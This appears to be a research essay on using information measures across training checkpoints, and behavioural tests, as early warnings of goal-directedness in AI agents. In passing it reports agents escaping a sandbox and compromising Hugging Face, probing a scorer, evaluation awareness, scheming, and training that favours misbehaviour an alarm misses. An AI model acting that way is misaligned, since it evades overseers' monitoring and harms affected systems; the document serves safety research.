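# Information-theoretic signals as early warnings of goal-directedness in frontier AI agents

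## What an early warning of goal-directedness would have to detect

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is aimed at bringing about some outcome. It ranges from very low in a thermostat to very high in a person saving for a house. AI safety researchers care about it because a capable system that persistently pursues the wrong outcome is much harder to correct than one that only makes mistakes.

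Information theory measures uncertainty and how much one thing reveals about another. Some researchers use it to measure how much a network stores about its surroundings, how strongly its parts depend on one another, and how much its actions influence what happens next. The proposal is to compute such quantities repeatedly while an AI agent trains. A change in their trend might show that the agent is becoming goal-directed before its behavior does.

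### Training, checkpoints and the reason to look early

A frontier agent is one of the most capable current AI models, run with tools such as a web browser or code editor so that it can act over many steps. Its core is a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the network in stages. In pretraining, it repeatedly guesses the next word or word-piece in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its guesses. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, describes the usual next stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic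 checker.

Reinforcement learning for agents covers whole chains of actions. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using models, describes a loop in which the model makes a tool call, observes what the environment returns, acts again, and receives a reward for finishing the task or for good intermediate steps. Pretraining only favours a likely next word, whereas this reward reinforces a long sequence of choices because of what it led to. If goals form anywhere in training, this is the obvious place to suspect. Such training can also be split into several parts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for everything after pretraining, has eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three stages of tool use (as a general, a coding and a search agent), and finally training on human preferences.

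A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one moment of training. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so someone can load it, give it a task, and record its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The proposed kind of alarm would compute its measure at every checkpoint and track how the value changes over training.

Most outside testing concentrates on the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that this may be too late. A worrying tendency could grow partway through training and then become hidden, because the model has internalised it or later training has removed its visible traces. Apollo Research thinks this is likely, but says it is very uncertain. There is evidence that relevant tendencies change a lot within a run. *Embedded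 Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

A developer who catches a change between two neighbouring checkpoints can examine the training data used between them and return to the earlier one. Models can also do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The training curves developers already watch won't help much, because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out, validation loss, a standard gauge of training progress, tracks task performance and does not capture worsening alignment.

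### Skill, effort and whose goal it is

Capability is what a system can do when it tries. An accountant might be able to find every error in a company's books, and do very well on a short written test, but be so bored that she checks the first page and goes home. Her colleague is slower and less able, but he checks every line twice and chases the missing receipts. He is more goal-directed than she is, so ranking them by skill would put them in the wrong order.

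Language models also sometimes fail to use capabilities they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave eight models simulated blocks whose heights they could learn only through noisy measurements. When the whole task was to estimate one block's height, the models measured it repeatedly. When the same estimates were a step towards building towers, every model took significantly fewer measurements per block. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Everitt and colleagues aim to measure this failure to use a capability, rather than the final score on the task. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the distinction still holds.

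The experimenters asked for the tower in the prompt, so it was an assigned goal. Everitt and colleagues say they did not test for any other goals the models might have picked up in training. That leaves out the case that worries people most, an unassigned goal, which is an outcome the system works towards even though nobody asked for it. An accountant who persistently embezzles may be just as goal-directed as one who persistently audits the books. A measure that reports only the degree of goal-directedness could therefore show that an agent has become more goal-directed without indicating what the goal is.

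Only the pursuit of unassigned goals is plainly alarming. Customers pay for agents that pursue assigned goals, though an agent that goes too far may use unsafe means to finish its task. Real cases can mix the two. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been assigned a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside investigators identified a drive to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked as one of the main motivations. Nobody had assigned the agents that goal. The extreme case is what Apollo Research calls scheming, where an AI covertly pursues misaligned goals and deliberately hides its intentions or capabilities from its developers.

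*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* separates the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable. An agent that follows a detailed checklist can look purposeful for as long as the checklist lasts, so behaviour on one task may not distinguish it from an agent that stores the goal itself. This is why researchers might look inside the network.

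### Entropy, mutual information, synergy and redundancy

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in something that can turn out several ways. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result, and a two-headed coin has none.

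Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces your uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin out of your sight and reports the result. If the reports are always true, each is worth one bit. If one in ten is wrong at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and a report is worth 0.53. If your friend answers without looking, it is worth nothing. A friend who always lies is worth a full bit again, since you can simply reverse the answer. So mutual information measures dependence and is indifferent to truth or purpose. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, ties it to prediction: information is whatever lets its holder predict better than chance. He also gives a practical warning. Real probabilities have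 to come from samples, and a small sample misses rare outcomes, which makes the estimated entropy too low. With a large network this is a serious problem, because the number of possible internal states is far beyond what anyone can sample.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the now standard framework for splitting up the information that several sources carry together. Redundancy is information available from each of several sources. If the result of a coin flip is written on two slips of paper, either slip gives you the whole bit, and the other adds nothing. Synergy is information available only from several sources jointly. The usual example is XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If the inputs are two fair coin flips, each one alone carries zero bits about the output, because the output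 is still a fifty-fifty guess until you know both.

| What you want to know | From the first source alone | From the second source alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin, copied onto two slips | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The output of XOR | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The results of two separate coins | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

A system can have both synergy and redundancy, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) combines the copied bit and XOR into one circuit that outputs a letter and a digit. Either input alone reveals the letter, but only both together reveal the digit, so the circuit has one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

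With two sources, there are four unknowns (redundancy, synergy, and the information unique to each source) but only three quantities we can compute directly, the three columns of the table, so we need an extra rule to find the unknowns. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common one, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts. This rule gives the right answer for the slips and for XOR. For the two separate coins, however, it gives one bit of redundancy, even though the coins have nothing in common, and one bit of synergy to bring the total to two. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) points out that two sources can provide the same amount of information without providing the same information, a distinction the rule misses. Riedl and Rosas accept that the rule may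 not suit every kind of data, and report that some of the aims behind the alternatives are incompatible with one another. A study that reports a rise in synergy has therefore measured that rise under one particular rule.

### Four measures, and what each one needs

Four measures built from these parts recur in the literature. They differ in how much access they require.

- Predictive information is usually the mutual information between an agent's actions now and its observations one step later. It needs only a log of actions and observations.
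- The representation measure R is the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond what current sensor readings give, so roughly memory plus a model of the world. It requires the network's internal states as well as a record of the environment.
- Integrated information, often written Φ, covers a family of measures of how far the whole system's dynamics exceed those of its parts taken separately. It requires the internal states of all the parts over time.
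- Empowerment is how much information an agent's actions can carry about its future states, which makes it a measure of control. It needs no internal access, but it does require knowing what would have followed from actions the agent did not take.

None of these definitions contains a goal, so any link to goal-directedness must come from argument or experiment. Measures that need only outward records can also be low for an agent that performs well. Adami gives the case of an agent that has memorized its route and moves correctly while its sensors give it poor information. Its actions no longer correlate with what it senses, so a version of predictive information measured from sensors to actions is low. The measures are also harder to apply to frontier agents. A small simulated robot's sensors and motors take a handful of values, but a frontier agent observes pages of returned text and acts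 through text and tool calls, so someone has to decide what counts as a state before computing anything.

### What a useful alarm must do

An existing monitor for emergent misalignment illustrates what such an alarm must do, although it is neither an information measure nor a detector of goal-directedness. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model's average activations had drifted along seven directions, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (acceptance of correction). The monitor uses this drift to predict the share of misaligned answers and raises a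 flag when the prediction exceeds 6%.

**An early warning would have to respond to goal-directedness and not merely to skill.** Almost any successful training run increases skill, and any signal that tracks skill will rise too. Adami thinks it clear that predictive information should increase as an agent learns to behave appropriately in a complex world, but an alarm must not go off just because a harmless agent gets better at its work. The remedy is a matched control. Nghiem and colleagues took a set of prompts about extreme sports, paired a dangerous and a harmless answer to each, and trained separate copies of each model on the two sets. Harmless training also moved the activations a long way, in one model 72% as far as dangerous training did. Distance alone was therefore a poor guide, but the pattern across all seven directions distinguished the two conditions, with 6.2% of dangerous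 checkpoints missed and 0.9% of safe ones flagged. The equivalent test for goal-directedness would need pairs of training runs that produce equally skilled agents that differ in how hard they pursue an outcome, which is much harder to arrange than swapping answers.

**The signal must change before behaviour does.** Lead time is the number of training steps between a signal's alarm and the first behavioural evidence of the change. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor fired before the models' answers crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. The median lead time was zero. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that their monitor is a cheap screening tool for deciding when to run expensive behavioural tests, but that it does not consistently give advance warning. An information measure that did no better might still save money on testing,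 but it would not be an early warning.

**An early warning must rarely give false alarms.** Across 468 checkpoints from unseen datasets, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. All five came from runs that later turned dangerous, so counting them as errors is a little strict. These results are excellent, but nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous because the experimenters had set out to make them so. If only one checkpoint in a thousand were dangerous, a 2% false alarm rate would produce about twenty false alarms for every true one, and a team working to a deadline would soon stop checking. The false alarm rate has to be lower when dangerous checkpoints are rarer, and nobody knows how rare they are in practice.

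An early warning would have to survive training pressure. Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) observes that developers can only reward behaviour that looks good. Misbehaviour that helps with the task keeps its reward only if the checker misses it, so over many rounds training favours hidden misbehaviour. If an alarm's reading feeds into the reward, training can likewise favour misbehaviour that the alarm misses. A signal can enter the reward by accident. Charnock and colleagues recount that a configuration error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on the model's private scratchpad in 8% of training episodes.

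A slower route involves no reward. A developer sees the alarm, returns to an earlier checkpoint, changes the data and tries again until the alarm stays quiet. Each repair may be sensible, but Apollo Research points out that the whole loop is itself a form of optimisation. After enough rounds, a quiet alarm may mean that the goal is gone, or only that the developer has selected a version of the model whose goal the alarm no longer detects. Keeping an information measure out of the reward function protects it only from the direct route.

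## The case for tracking information measures across training

Most checks on AI agents require somebody to decide in advance which unwanted outcome to look for, so they can miss an unassigned goal that nobody thought of. Information measures are attractive because their formulas don't specify a goal. Pursuing almost any outcome in a changing world requires an agent to remember things and combine those memories with what it observes now. If a measure detects both the remembering and the combining, it should rise for harmful and harmless goals alike, including goals nobody anticipated.

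The evidence for this argument is scattered across studies that mostly had other aims, and none of them measured goal-directedness in a frontier agent. Some researchers wanted a way to measure the complexity of evolved brains, and others wanted to know whether language models process information the way human brains do.

### Evolving a brain in a maze

An animat is a small simulated agent whose controlling network evolves to perform a task. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) bred animats to get through a maze. Each animat's network had 12 on/off nodes: six sensors, two motors, and four internal nodes with no fixed role. The maze was a series of walls, each with one door at a random spot. While an animat stands in a doorway, one of its sensors shows whether the next door lies to the right. The signal disappears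 as soon as the animat steps out, so the animat has to store it to use it.

Each of 64 separate runs began with a population of 300 random networks, which went through 50,000 generations of mutation and selection. The animats that made the most progress through the maze in 300 time steps left the most offspring. Edlund and colleagues then traced each final population back through its ancestors. This line of descent is much like a series of checkpoints, because every ancestor is a complete animat that the researchers could run again. They tested the ancestors at 500-generation intervals in new mazes and computed six measures each time.

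The hardest of the six to compute is integrated information, Φ. Take the network's next state and ask how well you could work out its present state from it. Then cut the network into parts and try again, this time using each part's next state to work out only that part's present. The extra uncertainty that the cut leaves you with is

Σ H(Pᵢ | Pᵢ′) − H(X | X′),

where X is the state of the whole network, Pᵢ is the state of part i, and a prime marks the next time step. Suppose two nodes start as fair coin flips and swap values at every step. They score 2 bits, because a node's own next value reveals nothing about its present value, while the pair's next values reveal both. Two nodes that just keep their own values score 0. Both pairs carry 2 bits from one step to the next, so the total amount of information can't tell them apart.

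Any network can look well integrated if you cut it in the wrong place, so Φ is measured at the cut that loses the least information, after adjusting for the size of the parts. A single unconnected node would reduce the whole network's Φ to zero, so Edlund and colleagues searched for the group of nodes with the highest Φ, which they call the main complex. In the table, S stands for the sensors, A for the motors and Xᵢ for a single node.

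| Measure | How to compute it | Rank correlation with final fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | Φ at the weakest cut, in the most integrated group of nodes | 0.937 |
| Atomic Φ | The same formula, with every node as its own part | 0.784 |
| Integration | Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X) | 0.776 |
| Predictive information | I(S:A′) | 0.63 |
| Synergistic information | I(X:X′) − Σ I(Xᵢ:Xᵢ′) | 0.553 |
| Total information | I(X:X′) | 0.335 |

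Predictive information runs from sensors to later motor states here, the reverse of the more usual direction.

In the run that Edlund and colleagues describe most fully, all six measures rose with fitness at first and levelled off when fitness did. They changed noticeably around generation 15,000, when this line of animats began to store the doorway signal. Near the end of the run, a single internal node held the signal until the animat reached the next wall. That animat scored 88% of the maximum, compared with 93% for a hand-written controller.

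The correlations in the table compare the 64 runs with one another near the end of evolution. Φ of the main complex had by far the highest, at 0.937. Part of that comes from a split between animats that never used the doorway signal, which scored below about 60%, and those that did, nearly all of which scored above 70%. But a clean split into two groups, with no order inside either, can produce a rank correlation of at most 0.75, so Φ must also have ranked animats correctly within the groups.

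Some theory supports the result. Adami reviews work by Rivoire and Leibler, who showed that under fairly general assumptions a population grows fastest when its members extract as much information as possible from their changing environment. Their proof requires that all the information come from the senses, so it doesn't apply when memory also guides action. Adami thinks integration measures do better in that case because they include what memory contributes.

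Edlund and colleagues' most important claim for an alarm is that biologists could use integration to learn how functionally complex a brain is without any fitness data. Biologists can rarely measure a real organism's fitness, because they would need to know everything that makes it succeed. They could measure integration instead if it reliably rises as a brain gets better at exploiting its surroundings. By the same reasoning, an observer who didn't know about the maze could have watched Φ rise and concluded that this network was becoming organised to do something.

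A single maze is limited evidence for this. Edlund and colleagues had a fitness score for every animat and used those scores to find out which of the six measures worked. Fitness also measured only progress through the maze, so the 0.937 correlation is as much evidence that Φ tracks skill as that it tracks goal-directedness. Φ can also be high without any behaviour. Edlund and colleagues point out that a dreaming brain could have high integrated information while its predictive information vanished. A signal that doesn't depend on behaviour might appear before the behaviour it is meant to warn of, but it might also appear without any behaviour ever following.

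### Memory that the senses do not supply

Integration describes how a network's parts hang together and leaves out what the network stores about its world. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed the representation measure R to fill that gap. It counts only what the current sensor readings do not give. With E for the environment, M for the agent's internal states and S for its sensors,

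R = I(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M).

The condition on S rules out cameras. A camera's state matches the scene in front of it almost perfectly, but all the information in that state has just come in through the lens, so the camera's R is zero.

Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the agent's sensors are currently blank. There is then one bit of uncertainty about the direction. If the agent's memory of the direction is right 90% of the time, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so R = 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits. If the sensors showed the direction, R would be zero however good the memory was, because memory would add no information.

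An agent that remembers the block's direction and uses that memory to catch blocks scores 0.53 bits, as does one that uses it to dodge them. A device that watches the block and stores its direction with the same accuracy, but never acts, also scores 0.53 bits. R can be measured without naming a goal, but it has the same value when there is no goal.

The case for tracking R therefore depends on why it rises. Marstaller and colleagues argue that evolving agents acquire representations because representations help them act. Memory that never affects behaviour doesn't help an animat reproduce, so growth in R is a reasonable hint that the animat is using its memory. This argument is much weaker for language models, because pretraining rewards prediction, and a model can gain memory of its world over years of computing time without acting on anything.

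Marstaller and colleagues tested R on a game of catch. An agent on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones as they fall diagonally. It has four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle, and five of the eight patterns they can show are ambiguous about what is overhead. To succeed, the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments. The researchers evolved two kinds of controller, each with 16 nodes. One was an artificial neural network whose wiring could evolve, and the other was a "Markov brain", a network of logic gates similar to those in the maze animats. They ran 200 experiments of 10,000 generations on each kind.

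Average R rose over the generations in both the Markov brains and the neural networks. Their internal states also carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the world at that moment, as you would expect of memory. The Markov brains ended with higher R and played better, and 18 of their 200 runs reached a perfect score. The best neural networks got 77 of 80 decisions right.

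Across the runs, R correlated with final fitness in the Markov brains (0.55) but not in the neural networks (−0.10, indistinguishable from zero). In an earlier experiment by the same team, which used neural networks with fixed wiring, R stayed roughly constant while the agents got better at the task. Frontier models are also neural networks with fixed wiring, so this result is the biggest problem for applying R to them. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that their neural networks struggled to form memories because each unit could only add up its inputs and squash the total. Today's models are much larger and handle memory differently, so they may not share the problem, but the old experiments give no reason to assume that R would track anything in them.

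In the block-catching animats, two plausible signs of growing purpose also came to move in opposite directions. Predictive information in their Markov brains rose early in evolution and then fell, while the share of motor activity that the sensors could not explain grew. The animats were relying less on what they saw and more on memory. An alarm triggered by rising predictive information would therefore have stopped signaling as this shift took place.

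R can be calculated without specifying a goal, but someone must choose which features of the world to include. The block game has 1,600 possible states, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects what they believed was important. The right features are easy to choose in a block game. For an agent working through a company's email, someone would have to guess which features matter, and an unassigned goal could easily depend on one they left out.

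Language agents raise a further difficulty because they keep much of their memory as text. Whoever computes R has to decide whether notes the agent can still read count as internal state or sensory input. If they count as sensory input, an agent that writes down its whole plan could have an R close to zero.

### Integration, prediction and success

If animats evolve memory and integration because their environments require them, harder environments should lead to more of both. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues examined this idea in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (2014) by analysing integrated information in evolving animats. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2024), Langer, van Oostrum and Ay cite that study and ask a related question: what integration results when an agent learns during its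 own lifetime?

Langer and colleagues used agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent builds an internal model of its world and picks actions that it expects to lead to preferred observations. Each agent had two wall sensors and drove around a racetrack. The researchers gave the agents an explicit preference for observations in which their bodies did not touch a wall, so this is a rare experiment in which the goal was written down. They trained 1,000 agents at each of three sizes, with two, three or four on-off nodes in the internal model, for 50,000 steps each. They tracked several integration measures alongside free energy, which in this set-up is how surprising the next observation is under the agent's model.

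Lower free energy went with higher integration on some of the measures. The link grew stronger with model size, and with four nodes it was strong for two measures. This seems to support the case for tracking integration, since it rose in the agents that had learned to predict their world. But free energy was almost unrelated to success at staying off the walls, with rank correlations of 0.02, −0.06 and −0.07 for the three sizes. A few agents had very low free energy and a success rate near zero, presumably because an agent stuck against a wall can easily predict its next observation. When the researchers removed the agents that were almost always stuck, the correlations improved only to −0.10, −0.33 and −0.27. In these agents, integration rose with how well the agent predicted its observations, which was a poor guide to whether it achieved the outcome it was built to prefer.

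### A synergistic core in language models

Researchers can compute Φ for animats, which have a dozen or so nodes, but a language model has too many possible cuts to compute it over all of them. For language models, they instead look at components two at a time.

Integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, extends Williams and Beer's framework to two parts of a system over time. It treats the present states of both parts as the sources and their next states as the targets. The two parts can hold information in four ways: redundantly, in the first part alone, in the second part alone, or synergistically. Information can change form between steps. For example, it has been copied if one part alone holds it now and each part holds it a step later. Combining the four present forms with the four next forms gives 16 possibilities, which researchers call atoms.

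Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this to attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier words while processing the current one. They had models write 100-token answers to prompts that ranged from grammar corrections to a dialogue comforting someone after a loss. For every token, they recorded the overall strength of each head's output as a single number. They then computed two atoms for every pair of heads, synergy that stays synergy from one token to the next and redundancy that stays redundancy. Finally, they ranked the heads on each atom and subtracted one rank from the other.

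The heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core. They found one in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in a DeepSeek model, where they measured larger modules called experts instead of heads. Earlier work on the human brain found a similar layout, with redundancy in the regions that handle sensing and movement and synergy in the regions in between.

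To test whether training creates this pattern, the researchers examined public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. The arrangement looked random at the earliest checkpoints, then the hump in the middle layers gradually appeared and stabilised as training went on. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from learning. This is the closest match in the literature on trained networks to the curve an alarm would follow, and the measure used no information about what any prompt was for.

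The score plotted in the curve is a difference between two rankings of the same heads, so its total over all heads is zero at every checkpoint. It can show synergy moving towards the middle layers, but not whether the model as a whole became more synergistic. The pattern also formed in pretraining, before the model had any reward to pursue. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the core may be a marker of learned competence or intelligence, which is a claim about capability.

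They also intervened on the models. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' next-word predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads hurt scores on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, more than adding it to random heads, and adding noise to redundant heads did the least harm. So the synergistic core contributes to the models' performance.

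In the most suggestive experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, while updating only half of its attention heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. Under reinforcement learning on MATH problems, updating the synergistic half gave better accuracy, by about 1.4 standard deviations over the random half and 5 over the redundant half, with five runs of each. Under supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which needs synergy, whereas fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any heads can do.

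I think the best argument for an alarm available from trained networks is that training on outcomes seems to act through the synergistic heads in a way that training on imitation does not. If goals form during training on outcomes, those heads would be a sensible place to watch. But the experiment measured accuracy after training different heads. It did not show that synergy rises as the model learns from reward, which an alarm would need. Synergistic heads also sit mostly in the middle layers, and the experiment compared them with redundant heads and random heads, so the benefit might come from training the middle of the network, whatever its synergy. The task was also limited to answering maths problems, with no tools and no long chain of actions.

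The paper lists further limits. Its analysis left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a model's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge. It also reduced each head's output to a single strength, which discards the content. The measure would therefore not detect a head switching from pointing towards one answer to pointing equally strongly towards its opposite, which is exactly what a change of goal could look like.

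Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, also tracked a different kind of synergy over training, with a picture and a question as the two sources and the model's answer as the target. They retrained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and saved four checkpoints in each of its two training stages. The first stage trains only the connector that feeds image features into the language model. The second, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model, and Xiu and colleagues identify this as the stage where the model learns to combine picture and text. Their calculation never uses the correct answers, which supports the idea that one can track a change in processing without scoring the task. However, they measured a change in how the model uses its inputs, and a model that only answers questions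 about pictures can improve at that without pursuing a goal.

### Does integration grow when agents learn from reward?

The most direct support for tracking information measures would be an integration measure that rises as an agent learns to pursue reward. According to Pae's *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026), Pigozzi and Levin's *The causally emergent alignment hypothesis* (2026) reports that one such measure, Φr, grows with training in reinforcement learning agents and moves with improvements in reward. The study's subtitle adds that causal emergence, which Φr is supposed to capture, predicts final reward.

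Φr is the sum of nine of the 16 ΦID atoms. It is meant to capture how far an agent's internal state, taken as a whole rather than as separate parts, predicts its own future. An agent that keeps the same purpose as its surroundings change might well score high on it, so if the case for tracking these measures is right, Φr should rise during reward training.

Pae tested whether Φr also grows without reward. The agent's environment was a small grid with three zones, where its observations were very noisy, fairly noisy or almost clear. It learned mainly by predicting what it would observe next. Its network had a fast part for immediate perception and a slow part that accumulated history, and Pae blocked the training signal for choosing actions from reaching the slow part. Pae trained 30 copies from different random starts, then recorded ten episodes from each of them and from each of 30 untrained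 copies.

Nearly all the Φr was in the slow part. In the trained agents it averaged 1.42 there, against 0.011 in the fast part. Shuffling the order of events within each episode reduced the 1.42 to 0.009, so the measure was detecting real temporal structure. But in the untrained agents, whose slow parts still had random parameters, Φr averaged 2.98. Pae had expected training to increase Φr, but it cut it by about half.

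The slow part is a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself at every step. This feedback alone links its present state to its future state, even before training. Anyone using Φr to measure organisation would have ranked the untrained agents above the trained ones.

Pae then split the total into groups of atoms, and here learning did leave a mark.

| Group of atoms | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
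|---|---|---|
| Whole now to whole next ("decoupling") | −0.51 | +0.12 |
| Whole now to parts next ("downward causation") | +3.41 | +1.22 |
| Contributions starting from the parts | +0.14 | +0.08 |

These values can be negative because the estimator measures information at each moment, and information at a given moment can be misleading. Decoupling shifted fairly consistently with training. Its average was positive in 9 of the 30 untrained agents and 22 of the 30 trained ones. Pae also swapped the noisy and clear zones mid-episode. After the swap, decoupling barely changed in the trained agents and only downward causation adjusted, whereas all three groups shifted in the untrained agents. Training seems to have produced decoupling that stays stable when the environment changes and downward causation that adapts to the change.

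Pae does not claim that this describes a stable purpose, appealing as that reading is, and the agent gives little reason to think it does. The agent had no reward, and Pae deliberately kept action training out of the part being measured. Pae also says that the experiment can't separate this particular kind of organisation from the effects of learning in recurrent networks generally. The calculation is also heavily simplified, because it reduces the slow part's 12 numbers to two averages before the decomposition.

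The two Φr studies conflict less than they first appear to. Pigozzi and Levin's agents learned from reward, unlike Pae's. According to Pae, the earlier study found that Φr and reward moved in the same direction over training, whereas Pae compared average Φr in trained and untrained agents. Both results would hold if Φr dropped sharply at the start of training and then rose with reward. Results from intermediate checkpoints would help settle whether this happened, but Pae did not report them.

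A high reading may come from the architecture, and learning can lower the reading, so the case can't rest on the simple claim that more integration means more purpose. A change in these measures is still informative, because training does reorganise how networks store and combine information, in the mazes and in Pythia as well as in Pae's grid, and researchers can detect this without naming a goal. But when several groups of atoms can each rise or fall, somebody will nearly always find one that moved. Pae looked for the effect of learning in the composition after the total had moved the wrong way, which is reasonable in research but useless in an alarm. A developer would have to fix the pattern in advance, and would need curves from many ordinary training runs of the same architecture to know what is normal.

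## The case for behavioural tests

An AI agent can only do harm by acting, so watching what it does is the most direct way to find out whether it is pursuing an outcome. Behavioural tests also avoid the problem Pae ran into, where an integration measure ranked untrained networks above trained ones because of how the networks were built. Researchers can give the same test to agents with completely different internals, without having to decide which parts to measure.

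The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. If you play against a chess computer, you will predict its moves far better by assuming it wants to win than by studying its circuits. On Dennett's view, that is reason enough to say it wants to win. Not everyone accepts this, but researchers who only want to compare models can use the idea without settling whether he is right.

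Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, make a practical argument for behavioural tests. They concede that these tests can't show whether a model explicitly represents a goal, but they don't think safety work depends on knowing this. A model that is much better than another at steering towards broad, open-ended outcomes would also be better at pursuing a deceptive goal if it ever developed one. Behaviour is often much easier to evaluate than mechanism, and they worry that developers may build deceptive models before anyone can reliably audit their internals.

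### Comparing what an agent does with what it can do

A score on a whole task can't distinguish a bored accountant from a less able one. Everitt and colleagues address this by defining goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They estimate what the model could achieve if it fully used its skills, then check how close it comes.

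In their simplest task, the model has three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings have a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In separate runs, the experimenters ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record how wrong its answers are. They then simulate an agent with exactly that measuring skill. The simulation takes the true heights, adds errors drawn from the recorded ones, and stacks the two blocks that look tallest. Averaged over 10,000 repetitions, this gives the score the model would get if it measured as carefully in the big task as in the small one. The final step compares that with the towers the model really built:

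GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score).

A model's goal-directedness (GD) score is 1 if it uses its skills fully and 0 if it does no better than chance. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair is 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors imply that it could average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its GD is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 16 cm scores 1 if its towers average 16 cm.

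The other tasks follow the same recipe with more skills.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, with heights unknown | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
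| Combined | Do all of this with heights unknown | All five |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the two measuring tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Several models reached full goal-directedness on the Cognitive Effort task, so a model can appear fully goal-directed on one task and fall short on another.

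Goal-directedness scores differ from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers nearly perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

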